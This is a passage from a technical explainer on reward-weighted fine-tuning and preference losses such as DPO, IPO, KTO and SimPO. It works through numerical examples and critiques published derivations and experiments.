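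The result is a weighted SFT loss on reference samples, with weight $w = e^{r/\beta}/Z$, or equivalently $e^{(r - V^*)/\beta}$. In the three-response example at $\beta = 1$, the weights of A, B and C are 0.43, 1.17 and 3.18. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 gives 0.215, 0.467 and 0.318, which are the probabilities under $\pi^*$. All the weights are positive, so even a sample of A raises A's log-likelihood a little, but A loses probability overall because B and C have larger weights.

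For this prompt alone, leaving out $Z$ would multiply the loss by 2.326 without moving its minimum. $Z$ matters when one network learns from many prompts, because comparing responses to the same prompt does not determine the overall level of their rewards. Adding 5 to every reward on one prompt would multiply its unnormalised weights by $e^5$, or about 148, and that prompt would dominate training. Dividing by $Z$ cancels the shift and gives every prompt an average weight of 1.

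Peters and Schaal (2007) introduced this idea for robot control as reward-weighted regression. The robot tries actions, each action gets a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, and a weighted regression refits the controller. Advantage-weighted regression, from Peng and colleagues (2019), first subtracts a learned estimate $V$ of the average reward, so the weight is $e^{(r-V)/\beta}$. With $V = 0.6$, the mean reward under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the example weights become 0.55, 1.49 and 4.06, each 1.28 times the exact weight. Subtracting $V$ removes arbitrary shifts in reward without computing $Z$. The remaining error is a factor of $e^{(V^*-V)/\beta}$, which is larger on prompts whose rewards vary more.

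*Simplify RLHF as Reward-Weighted SFT* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces Variational Alignment with Re-weighting (VAR), which applies the derivation to language models and does try to estimate $Z$. The journal version is titled *RLHF in an SFT Way* (2026).

### The contrast with A-LoL

Advantage-Leftover Lunch (A-LoL), by Baheti and colleagues (2024), also trains offline on weighted log-likelihoods, but it applies importance sampling to the policy gradient. As Du and colleagues present it, this turns an average over the current policy's samples into an average over reference samples. The weight becomes $\hat{A}\, \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where the advantage $\hat{A}$ stays fixed and the ratio changes as the policy learns.

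In the example, A-LoL's weights start at −0.6, 0.4 and 1.4. When C's probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.3, its weight has tripled to 4.2, so the probability rises faster. If training continued to convergence, this update would maximise the mean reward with no KL penalty, and the policy would always answer C. A-LoL clips the ratio to keep training stable. VAR's weight for C stays at 3.18, and $\pi^*$ minimises its loss.

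Du and colleagues argue that clipping also blurs small differences in reward. For two responses with rewards of 100 and 99, they calculate that a clipped method gives each a probability of about one half, whereas exponential weights at $\beta = 1$ give 73% and 27%. Their figure for the clipped method uses the raw reward as the weight, but A-LoL subtracts a baseline first. With a baseline of 98, the advantages are 2 and 1, so the probabilities become two thirds and one third. The methods differ more clearly in their targets, because only VAR's derivation includes the KL penalty.

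### The cost of a small β

When a few weights dominate an average, most of the samples contribute almost nothing to it. The effective sample size measures this loss:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size $N_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly the number of equally weighted samples that would give the same precision as the weighted samples. For $N$ reference samples with an average weight of 1, the fraction $N_{\text{eff}}/N$ approaches $1/\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w^2]$ as $N$ grows.

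| $\beta$ | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.15 | 1.90 | 88% |
| 1 | 0.43 | 1.17 | 3.18 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 6.12 | 25% |
| 0.25 | 0.003 | 0.17 | 9.30 | 12% |

At $\beta = 0.25$, a thousand reference responses have an effective sample size of about 115, and nearly all the weight is on copies of C. A larger $\beta$ wastes fewer responses but lowers the mean reward under $\pi^*$, which is 1.93 at $\beta = 0.25$ and 1.10 at $\beta = 1$.

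The example is a mild case, because C makes up a tenth of the samples and so the fraction cannot fall below 10%. With real models it can fall much lower. If the rewards of reference responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the fraction is exactly $e^{-(s/\beta)^2}$. This is 37% at $\beta = s$, 1.8% at $\beta = s/2$, and about one in nine million at $\beta = s/4$. When $\beta$ is small enough, no realistic dataset contains enough of the high-reward responses that receive most of the weight.

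Reward-weighted regression normally samples again between updates, which makes the problem much smaller. Two rounds at $\beta = 1$ end at the same policy as one round at $\beta = 0.5$ if the second round samples from the first round's policy and uses it as the reference. The effective sample sizes are 61% and 70% in the two rounds, compared with 25% in the single round. But each further round lowers the effective $\beta$, and after enough rounds the policy always answers C.

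A second penalty can stop this drift. Let $\pi_t$ be the policy at the start of a round, and add a penalty $\eta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_t)$ to the usual one. The same algebra that gave $\pi^*$ shows that samples from $\pi_t$ now need weights proportional to

$$\Big(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_t}\Big)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)} e^{\,r/(\beta+\eta)}$$

The exponent on the reward is smaller, so the weights are more even, and at $\pi_t = \pi^*$ they are all equal. Repeated rounds therefore converge to $\pi^*$. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* also regularises towards both the starting model and the current policy, and derives a weighted SFT loss.

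### How VAR estimates the normaliser

With several responses to each prompt, the natural estimate of $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the group. Dividing by this average gives biased weights when groups are small. In a group of one, for example, the response always gets a weight of 1, whatever its reward. With groups of two sampled from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the loss in the example is lowest when A, B and C have probabilities 0.37, 0.47 and 0.16. This puts A about halfway from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to $\pi^*$, and C somewhat less than halfway.

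VAR trains on a single response per prompt, so it has no group to average over. Du and colleagues instead borrow the responses to the other prompts in the batch. For a batch of $B$ prompts $x_i$ with responses $y_i$, the journal version uses

$$\hat{Z}(x_i) = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{j=1}^{B} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x_i)\, e^{r(x_i, y_j)/\beta}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r(x_i, y_i)/\beta}}{\hat{Z}(x_i)}$$

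The reward model therefore scores every response in the batch against every prompt. Du and colleagues compute these scores before training and store them. One epoch on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model took 37 minutes, compared with 28 for SFT.

$Z$ is a sum over every response the model could give, but their justification treats the $B$ responses as draws from a uniform distribution, which covers only those $B$ texts. The formula therefore keeps at most $B$ terms of the sum, and most of these are tiny, because an answer to one question is a very improbable answer to another. If a 200-token answer is less probable after the wrong prompt by only 0.2 nats (units of natural log) per token, its total probability is lower by a factor of $e^{40}$, or about $2 \times 10^{17}$. Its reward would have to be $40\beta$ higher to make up for that, and off-topic answers usually score lower.

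If the term with $j = i$ dominates, then $\hat{Z}(x_i) \approx \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x_i)\, e^{r(x_i,y_i)/\beta}/B$. The reward appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the weight and cancels:

$$w_i \approx \frac{B}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

Du and colleagues wrote the weight differently in the first version of the paper. There $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x_i)$ also multiplies the numerator and $\hat{Z}$ is a sum, so a dominant $j = i$ term gives a weight of 1. Here is what each formula does in the example, with responses drawn from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a batch of eight, and other prompts' answers too improbable to count:

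| Weight | A | B | C | Policy at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, $e^{r}/Z$ | 0.43 | 1.17 | 3.18 | 0.215, 0.467, 0.318 |
| Journal version | 16 | 20 | 80 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| First version | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 |

In both versions, the policy that minimizes the loss doesn't depend on the rewards. The journal version's weights cancel the reference probabilities, which leads to a uniform policy. The first version's weights are the same as in plain SFT, so training reproduces the data.

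Response length creates an exception. A response of ten off-topic tokens can be more probable than one of 200 relevant tokens, so a short response elsewhere in the batch may dominate a long response's sum. In the first version, the long response then gets a weight near zero, again almost regardless of its reward.

The journal version's formula also produces weights far too large for 32-bit arithmetic when the text is of realistic length. A 200-token response with an average log-probability of −1 per token has a probability of $e^{-200}$, and its weight in a batch of eight would be about $6 \times 10^{87}$. A working implementation must contain some rescaling that the formula leaves out, such as averaging log-probabilities over tokens. That would shrink the gap between relevant and off-topic answers and let the reward have some effect on the weights again, but the result would no longer be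 an estimate of $Z$.

The ablation on batch size doesn't establish whether the rewards matter. Du and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and averaged its scores on four tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and reasoning. The more compute-intensive alternative was to estimate $Z$ from eight dedicated samples of the reference policy.

| Estimate of $Z$ | Average score |
|---|---|
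| Batch of 2 | 67.49 |
| Batch of 4 | 68.28 |
| Batch of 8 | 68.42 |
| 8 reference samples per prompt | 68.32 |

Du and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to batch size, and they show that the variance of $\hat{Z}$ drops sharply between batches of 2 and 8. However, an estimate can have low variance and still miss almost all of $Z$. The scores would also look much the same if the rewards had cancelled, because the batch size would then either have no effect on the weights or multiply them all by a constant, which the AdamW optimiser largely ignores. Comparing VAR with plain SFT on the same responses would separate the two explanations, but the score tables, in which VAR mostly beats DPO, do not include this comparison.

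The data raise another difficulty. The derivation assumes responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, whereas VAR's training responses come from existing preference datasets. For the ablation, several other language models had written four answers to each prompt, and Du and colleagues kept the one with the best average score from GPT-4. The correct weight for responses from a sampling policy $\mu$ is

$$\frac{\pi^*}{\mu} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\mu} \cdot \frac{e^{r/\beta}}{Z}$$

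Without the factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\mu$, the loss is minimised by a policy proportional to $\mu\, e^{r/\beta}$, so $\mu$ takes the place of the reference policy. If $\mu$ gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, training ends at 0.04, 0.11 and 0.86 instead of $\pi^*$. That policy has a higher expected reward than $\pi^*$ because the data already favoured C. Choosing the best of four answers has a similar effect, which may account for much of VAR's success.

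### Filtering and a lower bound on reward

Running SFT only on good responses is a weighted loss, with a weight of 1 for each response that passes and 0 for the rest. Suppose a checker accepts B and C and rejects A. SFT on the accepted samples from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ then leads to probabilities of 0 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.2 for C, which is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ renormalized over the correct responses.

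With rewards of 0 and 1, exponential weights give the same policy as filtering in the limit as $\beta$ goes to zero. A right answer has $e^{1/\beta}$ times the weight of a wrong one, so the wrong answers' share of the total weight goes to zero. The effective sample size, as a fraction of all samples, then equals the pass rate, here 50%. Filtering picks the policy closest to the reference in reverse KL among those that always answer correctly.

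Filtering also has a justification that does not mention $\pi^*$. Start from the expected reward and rewrite it over samples from $\mu$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] = \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\frac{\pi}{\mu}\, R\Big]$$

For every positive number $u$, $u \ge 1 + \log u$, with equality only at $u = 1$. Put $u = \pi/\mu$ and multiply by $R$. This step needs $R \ge 0$, because a negative factor would reverse the inequality. Then

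$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] \ge \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[R\Big(1 + \log \frac{\pi}{\mu}\Big)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\mu[R \log \pi] + \text{constant}$$

The constant does not depend on $\pi$. For rewards of 0 and 1, the remaining term is the pass rate times the average log-likelihood of the accepted responses, so SFT on filtered data maximises a lower bound on the expected reward.

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, state the bound without the constant. That version is true, but it carries little information about the reward itself: log-likelihoods are never positive, so the right-hand side is never above zero, and the reward is never below it. With the constant included, one can see how loose the bound is. In the example, with B and C counting as right:

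| Policy (A, B, C) | Expected reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0.8, 0.2 | 1 | 0.847 |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.750 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | $-\infty$ |

The bound is exact at the sampling policy, where its gradient also equals the true policy gradient. It loosens as $\pi/\mu$ moves away from 1 in either direction on the correct answers. The last policy always answers correctly, but its bound is minus infinity because it gives zero probability to one of the correct answers in the data.

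### Tightening the bound with iw-SFT

Importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT), by Qin and Springenberg (2025), addresses this looseness. Its weights come from inserting a second distribution $q$ into the derivation and applying the inequality to $\pi/q$ instead of $\pi/\mu$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] = \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\frac{q}{\mu}\, \frac{\pi}{q}\, R\Big] \ge \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\frac{q}{\mu}\, R\Big(1 + \log \frac{\pi}{q}\Big)\Big]$$

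This is again weighted SFT, with weights $(q/\mu)R$. The bound is exact wherever $\pi$ equals $q$, so a recent copy of the policy is the natural choice for $q$. Maximising a bound that is exact at the current policy cannot lower the expected reward. Qin published the code as *Importance Weighted Supervised Fine Tuning (iw-SFT)* and describes weights that rise or fall for individual data points during training and give a much tighter bound than SFT.

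When rewards are graded, tightening the bound can raise the mean reward further. With the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, weighting reference samples by reward alone leads to probabilities of 0, 0.667 and 0.333 and a mean reward of 1.33. Further training on the same weights changes nothing. Setting $q$ to that policy and refitting on the same stored responses moves B and C to 0.5 each and raises the mean reward to 1.5. Repeating this twice raises it to 1.67 and then 1.8, and it approaches 2 with more repetitions.

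The policy then moves toward producing only C. A tighter bound is closer to the expected reward, and maximizing it without a KL penalty leads to the collapse that Korbak and colleagues warn about. Plain SFT avoids this in the example only because its bound is loose. The weights $q/\mu$ also multiply across tokens, so they become uneven in long responses and reduce the effective sample size, as small values of $\beta$ do. For demonstrations written by people, $\mu$ is unknown and has to be approximated with a model.

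### Dynamic fine-tuning

Other methods reweight the loss without a reward model. They start from demonstrations that are all presumed to be good, and compute the weights from the model being trained.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the SFT gradient as a policy gradient. For a demonstration $y^*$,

$$\nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi(y \mid x)}\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\Big]$$

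where $\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]$ is 1 if the sampled response matches the demonstration and 0 otherwise. Read this way, SFT rewards exact copies and inflates the reward by $1/\pi$, which is enormous for demonstrations that the model finds unlikely. Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) cancels the inflation by multiplying the loss by $\pi(y^* \mid x)$, held constant when the gradient is taken.

Because $\pi \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi$, the corrected update raises the demonstration's probability instead of its logarithm. For a long response that probability is practically zero and so is the gradient. Wu and colleagues therefore apply the weight to each token separately, which gives the loss

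$$-\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t) \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the demonstration's token $t$ and $\mathrm{sg}$ marks a value held constant. Its gradient is that of $-\sum_t p_t$, so the exact link to a reward for the whole response is gone.

The weight changes how much the model learns from each token. SFT raises the correct token's pre-softmax score in proportion to $1 - p_t$, while DFT raises it in proportion to $p_t(1-p_t)$.

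| Probability of the correct token | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| DFT | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

SFT's gradient is largest on tokens to which the model assigns low probability, whereas DFT's gradient on those tokens is close to zero. The two methods also have different optima. If demonstrations answer A, B and C in the proportions 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the optimal model under SFT reproduces those proportions, while the optimal model under DFT always answers A.

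SFT draws demonstrations from a dataset rather than sampling from $\pi$, and gives each a weight of 1. As the table shows, its gradient with respect to a token's score never exceeds 1 in magnitude. This weakens Wu and colleagues' argument that the factor $1/\pi$ makes SFT gradients unstable. Their experimental evidence is stronger. They fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions, and DFT had a higher benchmark average than SFT on all five. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model, the average over five mathematics benchmarks was 15.92 before training, 18.01 after SFT and 31.58 after DFT.

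### Anchored and proximal variants

DFT gives little weight to tokens the model finds unlikely, so it should do worse than SFT when those tokens carry the new information. Zhu and colleagues found this on medical questions. After training on 10,000 examples, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters averaged 33.37 with SFT and 29.19 with DFT, compared with 31.38 before fine-tuning. They attribute DFT's lower score to drift. As training proceeds, DFT's weights concentrate on demonstrations the model already finds likely, which makes those demonstrations even more likely.

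Their remedy, Anchored SFT, adds $\lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{base}} \| \pi)$ to the DFT loss, where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before fine-tuning and $\lambda$ is 0.05. This is a forward KL, so its gradient is that of SFT on the base model's own predictions. Anchored SFT raised the medical average to 42.03. SFT with a KL term scored 30.95, so the penalty alone does not explain the gain. The benefit was less consistent on mathematics. With 100,000 training examples, Anchored SFT scored 30.50 and DFT scored 26.04, but with 30,000, Anchored SFT scored 27.18 and DFT scored 27.66.

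Zhu and colleagues also place DFT within the lower-bound framework, showing that it corresponds to a $q$ proportional to the data distribution times the current policy. They prove that the resulting bound is strictly tighter than SFT's whenever the demonstrations differ in probability. The proof omits the bound's constant, though, and restoring it can make SFT's bound the tighter one. If $q$ covers only right answers, the full bound is $1 - \mathrm{KL}(q \| \pi)$. Suppose the policy already matches the filtered data, with probabilities of 0.8 for B and 0.2 for C. Plain SFT, which sets $q$ to the filtered data, then has an exact bound of 1. DFT's $q$ is 0.94 for B and 0.06 for C, which gives a bound of 0.92. The claimed tightness therefore doesn't explain DFT's results well.

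PPO's clipping can also limit drift. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives every demonstration token an advantage of 1 and computes its probability ratio against a recent copy of the policy. The token's weight becomes zero once the ratio exceeds 1.28.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on long mathematics solutions scored slightly lower on mathematics with Proximal SFT than with SFT, 46.98 against 47.99. But it kept more of its other abilities with Proximal SFT, averaging 61.26 against 57.90 on seven other benchmarks. Most of that advantage comes from IFEval, a test of following instructions, where the score fell from 73.94 to 54.42 with SFT but only to 73.03 with Proximal SFT.

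### Weights from the model's success rate

*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) weights whole demonstrations by how often the model currently gets their questions wrong. The model answers each training question twice, a program checks both answers, and the demonstration's weight is the fraction that are wrong (0, 0.5 or 1). The method needs no reward model, but it needs questions with checkable answers.

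The weight $1 - p$, where $p$ is the success rate, is also the advantage of a right answer when the baseline is the average reward. In RLOO, the model must sample a right answer before that answer can receive the weight, which happens with probability $p$, so hard questions contribute little. Here the dataset always supplies a right answer, but the direction of the update then comes from a solution the model did not write, in this case one from a much larger Qwen model.

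Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on 10,000 multiple-choice mathematics questions. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, SFT lowered accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, from 56.4% to 52.2%. Self-weighting raised it to 57.4%, and GRPO with eight attempts per question reached 59.4%. The smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) scored 24.2% with either SFT or self-weighting and 36.2% with GRPO.

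## DPO and related losses on pairs of responses

Weighted SFT needs a reward, or at least a pass/fail label, for each response, but preference data record only which of two responses a person chose. RLHF first fits a reward model to these choices. DPO skips that step by writing the reward in terms of the policy and fitting the policy to the choices.

### Deriving the loss

Solving the formula for the optimal policy for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The Bradley–Terry model needs only that difference. Rafailov and colleagues put the difference into the model, with the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, and maximise the likelihood of the recorded choices. For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

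$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \hat{r}(y_w) - \hat{r}(y_l), \qquad \hat{r} = \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

The quantity $\hat{r}$ is a response's implicit reward, and $m$ is the margin between the winner's implicit reward and the loser's. The formula is the ordinary reward-model loss with implicit rewards in place of the reward network's scores. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this substitution loses no generality, because every reward function matches some policy's implicit reward up to a constant for each prompt, and these constants cancel when two responses to the same prompt are compared.

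In the three-response example, the implicit rewards of A, B and C under $\pi^*$ are −0.844, 0.156 and 1.156. These are the true rewards minus the soft value, so neighbouring values differ by 1, as the true rewards do.

In the standard DPO procedure, the pairs are sampled from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. When the responses come from other models, as they usually do in public datasets, Rafailov and colleagues first run SFT on the winning responses and use the resulting model as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

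### Equal and opposite weights

The derivative of $-\log \sigma(m)$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, which gives the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

DPO has the same gradient as a weighted SFT loss in which the winner's weight is $+\beta\sigma(-m)$ and the loser's is $-\beta\sigma(-m)$. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability, according to the implicit rewards, that the loser wins. Training starts at the reference policy, where $m = 0$ and the weights are $\pm 0.5\beta$. They shrink to $\pm 0.12\beta$ at $m = 2$ and grow to $\pm 0.88\beta$ at $m = -2$, so pairs that the implicit rewards rank in the wrong order get the largest weights. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing $\sigma(-m)$ from the update can cause the model to degenerate.

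Take the pair B and A at $\beta = 1$, and suppose that people prefer B with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.731$, as their rewards of 1 and 0 imply. Let $m$ be B's margin over A. A win for B pushes the margin up with strength $\sigma(-m)$, and a win for A pushes it down with strength $\sigma(m)$. The average push is

$$0.731\,\sigma(-m) - 0.269\,\sigma(m) = 0.731 - \sigma(m)$$

which vanishes exactly at $m = 1$, the true difference in reward. B is then 2.17 times as likely as A, the same ratio as under $\pi^*$. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) states the general rule: an update raises a response if its true probability of winning exceeds the probability that the current policy implies.

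Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) claim to prove in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* that DPO's target is not $\pi^*$. Their claim can hold only if some assumption behind DPO fails. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the comparisons connect all the responses, the loss is lowest only where every margin equals the true reward difference, and $\pi^*$ is the only policy with those margins.

### When one response always wins

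Suppose B wins every comparison. The average push becomes $1 - \sigma(m)$, which is positive at every finite margin, so the loss keeps falling toward zero as $m$ grows and no finite margin minimizes it. If training continues indefinitely, it drives A's probability relative to B's to zero, however large $\beta$ is.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) bases its main objection to DPO on this case. The KL penalty has less effect as preferences become more consistent, and small samples can look consistent even when the underlying preferences are not. If people prefer B 73.1% of the time, B still wins all of three comparisons with probability 0.39. If each pair has only one label, the observed win rate of the preferred response is always 100%.

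A reward model trained on the same labels has the same problem, since the scores that minimise its loss are also infinitely far apart. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids this in practice because regularised reward models underfit, and that DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model. Stopping DPO early restores some of this protection.

Their own remedy changes the objective. Under Bradley–Terry, maximising reward amounts to maximising the average log-odds of winning, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, which is infinite at $p = 1$. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) maximises the average probability of winning instead, with the same KL penalty. Its loss on a pair is

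$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 = \frac{1}{\beta^2}\Big(m - \frac{1}{2}\Big)^2$$

IPO's target for the log-ratio gap is $1/(2\beta)$, which corresponds to an implicit-reward margin of one half. If B always beats A, IPO at $\beta = 1$ stops favoring B further once B is 1.32 times as likely as A. Past the target, the weights change sign, so the update lowers the winner's probability and raises the loser's, which DPO's update never does.

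Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on three actions, with one comparison for each pair: $a$ beat $b$, $b$ beat $c$ and $a$ beat $c$. After 18,000 steps, the DPO policy always chose $a$ at every regularisation strength they tried, while the IPO policy stayed near the reference policy when regularisation was strong.

However, IPO's optimum is no longer $\pi^*$. In the example, with pairs sampled from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\beta = 1$, IPO's optimum gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.434, 0.434 and 0.131, while $\pi^*$ gives them 0.215, 0.467 and 0.318. Probabilities of winning differ by less than 1 while the rewards differ by up to 2, so IPO moves the policy less far from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ at the same $\beta$.

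*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes IPO as adding a constant margin to the reference policy's log-ratio. If the reference strongly favours the loser, the loss can be zero while the loser is still more likely than the winner. For instance, when C beats B, IPO at $\beta = 1$ raises C's probability from 0.25 to 0.41 times B's. This isn't necessarily a fault, because $\pi^*$ also makes B more likely than C.

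### KTO and SimPO

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, do without pairs. Each response carries a label, desirable or undesirable, and the loss follows a model of human gains and losses by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky. Write $s$ for a response's implicit reward minus a reference point:

$$s = \beta\Big(\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - z_0\Big)$$

Here $z_0$ is a rough estimate of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}})$, treated as a constant in the gradient. If both labels count equally, the loss is $1 - \sigma(s)$ for a desirable response and $1 - \sigma(-s)$ for an undesirable one. The weights are therefore $+\beta\sigma(s)\sigma(-s)$ and $-\beta\sigma(s)\sigma(-s)$, respectively. Both are largest in magnitude at $s = 0$ and shrink as $s$ moves away from 0 in either direction.

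The table gives the weight of a winning or desirable response at $\beta = 1$. For IPO, it uses the version of the loss that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues multiply by $\beta$.

| Margin ($m$, or $s$ for KTO) | −4 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| IPO | 9.00 | 1.00 | 0 | −7.00 |
| KTO | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The methods differ most at −4, where the policy strongly disagrees with the label. DPO gives such a pair nearly its full weight, IPO gives it even more, and KTO gives it almost none. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this low weight protects KTO from mislabelled data, but concede that it can also make KTO skip difficult examples the model needs. In one ablation, they gave KTO a logistic loss like DPO's, so that badly ranked responses kept their weight. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 53.5% to 42.5%.

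Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, remove the reference policy instead. Their reward is the average log-likelihood per token, and the winner must lead by a fixed amount $\gamma$:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma(m_S), \qquad m_S = \frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma$$

The weights are $+\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\sigma(-m_S)$ on the winner and $-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\sigma(-m_S)$ on the loser. A 100-token winner therefore has twice the absolute weight of a 200-token loser. The loss uses average log-likelihoods because a model generates text from its own likelihoods, not from ratios to a reference. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the winner had the higher average log-likelihood in only about half of the training pairs.

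SimPO's loss omits $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so its optimum need not match $\pi^*$. Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate and varied data to keep the model near its starting point. Because SimPO keeps the logistic form, it also has no finite minimum on a pair where the same response always wins.

### Do negative weights make the loss unbounded?

DPO, KTO and SimPO all give negative weights to some responses. Du and colleagues argue that negative weights destabilise training because they make the loss unbounded below, and they name DPO and A-LoL as methods at risk. Their own method, VAR, uses only positive weights.

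The argument is correct for fixed weights, including RLOO's weights on a single batch. With weights of +0.5 on response B and −0.5 on response A, the incentive to lower A's probability further never weakens.

DPO's weights match these only at the first step. Once the margin $m$ is large, they shrink roughly as $e^{-m}$. Suppose the model has one adjustable score per response and B always wins. By the time fixed weights of ±0.5 have pushed the margin to 50, DPO with the same learning rate has reached a margin of only 4.6. DPO's actual loss, $-\log \sigma(m)$, cannot fall below zero, even though DPO gives the losing response a negative weight. Du and colleagues prove the same lower bound for losses with positive weights. Without clipping, A-LoL's negative weights also shrink, because each contains the factor $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

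An ablation of KTO illustrates how much performance can drop when the weights don't shrink. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a straight line, which gives every desirable response the same positive weight and every undesirable one the same negative weight throughout training. The score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of hard reasoning tasks, fell from 52.6 to 6.1, far below the SFT model's 46.3. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 58.6 to 57.3.

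Even if the loss has a lower bound, A's log-likelihood can fall indefinitely when B always wins, and B's probability may not rise.

### When the winner's probability falls

DPO's loss depends on the winner and the loser only through their margin. This margin can grow while both responses become less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls by a larger factor. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that sending the loser's probability to zero is enough to optimise the objective, whatever happens to the winner's.

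The average log-probability of the winning responses can fall during training even as the preference loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The lost probability must go to other responses, which is benign if they are as good as the winning ones and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Earlier explanations were limited model capacity, long responses, large datasets and the SFT stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They trained three models with DPO, ten times each, with each run using a different prompt. The table gives the average probability of the preferred token before DPO and at its lowest point during training.

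| Model | Preferred over | Before | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 |

Training Llama to prefer "Yes" over "No" made "Yes" less likely and other spellings of "yes" more likely, which is harmless. Training OLMo to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely. The preferred response also lost probability in models that had skipped the SFT stage, and when IPO was used instead of DPO.

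### Why it happens

In a model with one adjustable score per response, this behaviour never occurs when training on a single pair. The update raises B's score by as much as it lowers A's, so B's probability always goes up. A real network, however, computes all its scores from shared parameters. Suppose the example model has a single parameter $\theta$, which adds nothing to A's score, $\theta$ to B's and $3\theta$ to C's. At $\beta = 1$, B's margin over A is $\theta$. Training on B over A raises $\theta$, which raises C's score three times as much as B's, although C appears in no comparison.

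| Margin $m$ | DPO loss if B always wins | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.389 | 0.420 | 0.191 |
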